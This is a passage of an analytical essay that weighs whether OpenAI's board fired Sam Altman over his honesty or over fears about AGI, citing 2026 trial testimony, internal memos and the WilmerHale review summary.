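Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman. Toner said in 2024 that all four had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). At trial, she testified that there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026) and described a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Murati, who wasn't a director, complained that he said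 "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman rejected the descriptions of him as dishonest. The jury sided with him and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The case was about the charity, so the verdict doesn't settle why the board fired Altman.

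In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported her removal. He also said he hadn't had much contact with her or McCauley, which makes it less likely that the three were zealots acting on a shared belief.

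Two episodes after the firing suggest that beliefs about AGI influenced some directors. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, Toner replied, according to Sutskever, that this would be consistent with the company's mission. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive. Directors worried only about getting accurate reports would have been unlikely to go that far. But the board had a duty to put the mission above the company, and by then the directors were trying to end a crisis they had badly misjudged.

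Sutskever opposed the merger. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He said he changed sides to save the company. If he had believed that Altman was leading humanity to ruin, he should have been willing to lose OpenAI. But he might have thought that Altman would continue at Microsoft with the same staff, so losing OpenAI would achieve nothing.

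The day after the firing, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board hadn't fired Altman over malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap wasn't a director, and he had anxious employees to calm. Emmett Shear, whom the board hired as interim chief executive that weekend, is a better witness. He also said the board hadn't fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and he had little reason to hide one because he had publicly favoured slowing AI development.

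The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI wrote the summary itself, and people involved in the review say WilmerHale never produced a written report to check it against. The summary's wording also doesn't exclude doubts about whether Altman should control AGI, which a director could have while being satisfied that every product was safe.

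### A higher standard of honesty

Even if the board fired Altman for dishonesty, its belief that the stakes were enormous could help explain why it thought the dishonesty was enough to dismiss him. A board that thinks its company may build the most powerful technology in history will tolerate less dishonesty from the person in charge. Directors of a company with less at stake might have responded to the same behaviour by hiring him a management coach.

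This reading fits Sutskever's "finger on the button" comment, his testimony and Toner's account of a board that couldn't believe what its chief executive told it. It also requires us to assume much less than the apocalyptic explanation does. The directors could have held Altman to a higher standard because of OpenAI's mission, even if they didn't expect AGI soon.

If the directors fired Altman because they feared AGI, they would probably have fired him even if he had been honest and released the same products at the same speed. If the stakes only made them demand more honesty, they would have kept him. Their private messages from autumn 2023 could help decide between the two explanations. The apocalyptic explanation would be supported by messages mainly about how soon AGI would arrive or which research to stop, or by instructions to Altman's successor to slow down. Messages mainly about whether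 Altman had told them the truth would support the other. The directors' choice of successors is ambiguous, since they first appointed Murati, whose known complaints were about management, and then Shear, who wanted AI to slow down.

Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman, and he testified that his lawyers have a copy. The memo might show whether he judged colleagues by their conduct or by their attitude to AGI. No published testimony connects the bunker remark, or the fear behind it, to the directors' votes, so the remark is not yet evidence about the firing.
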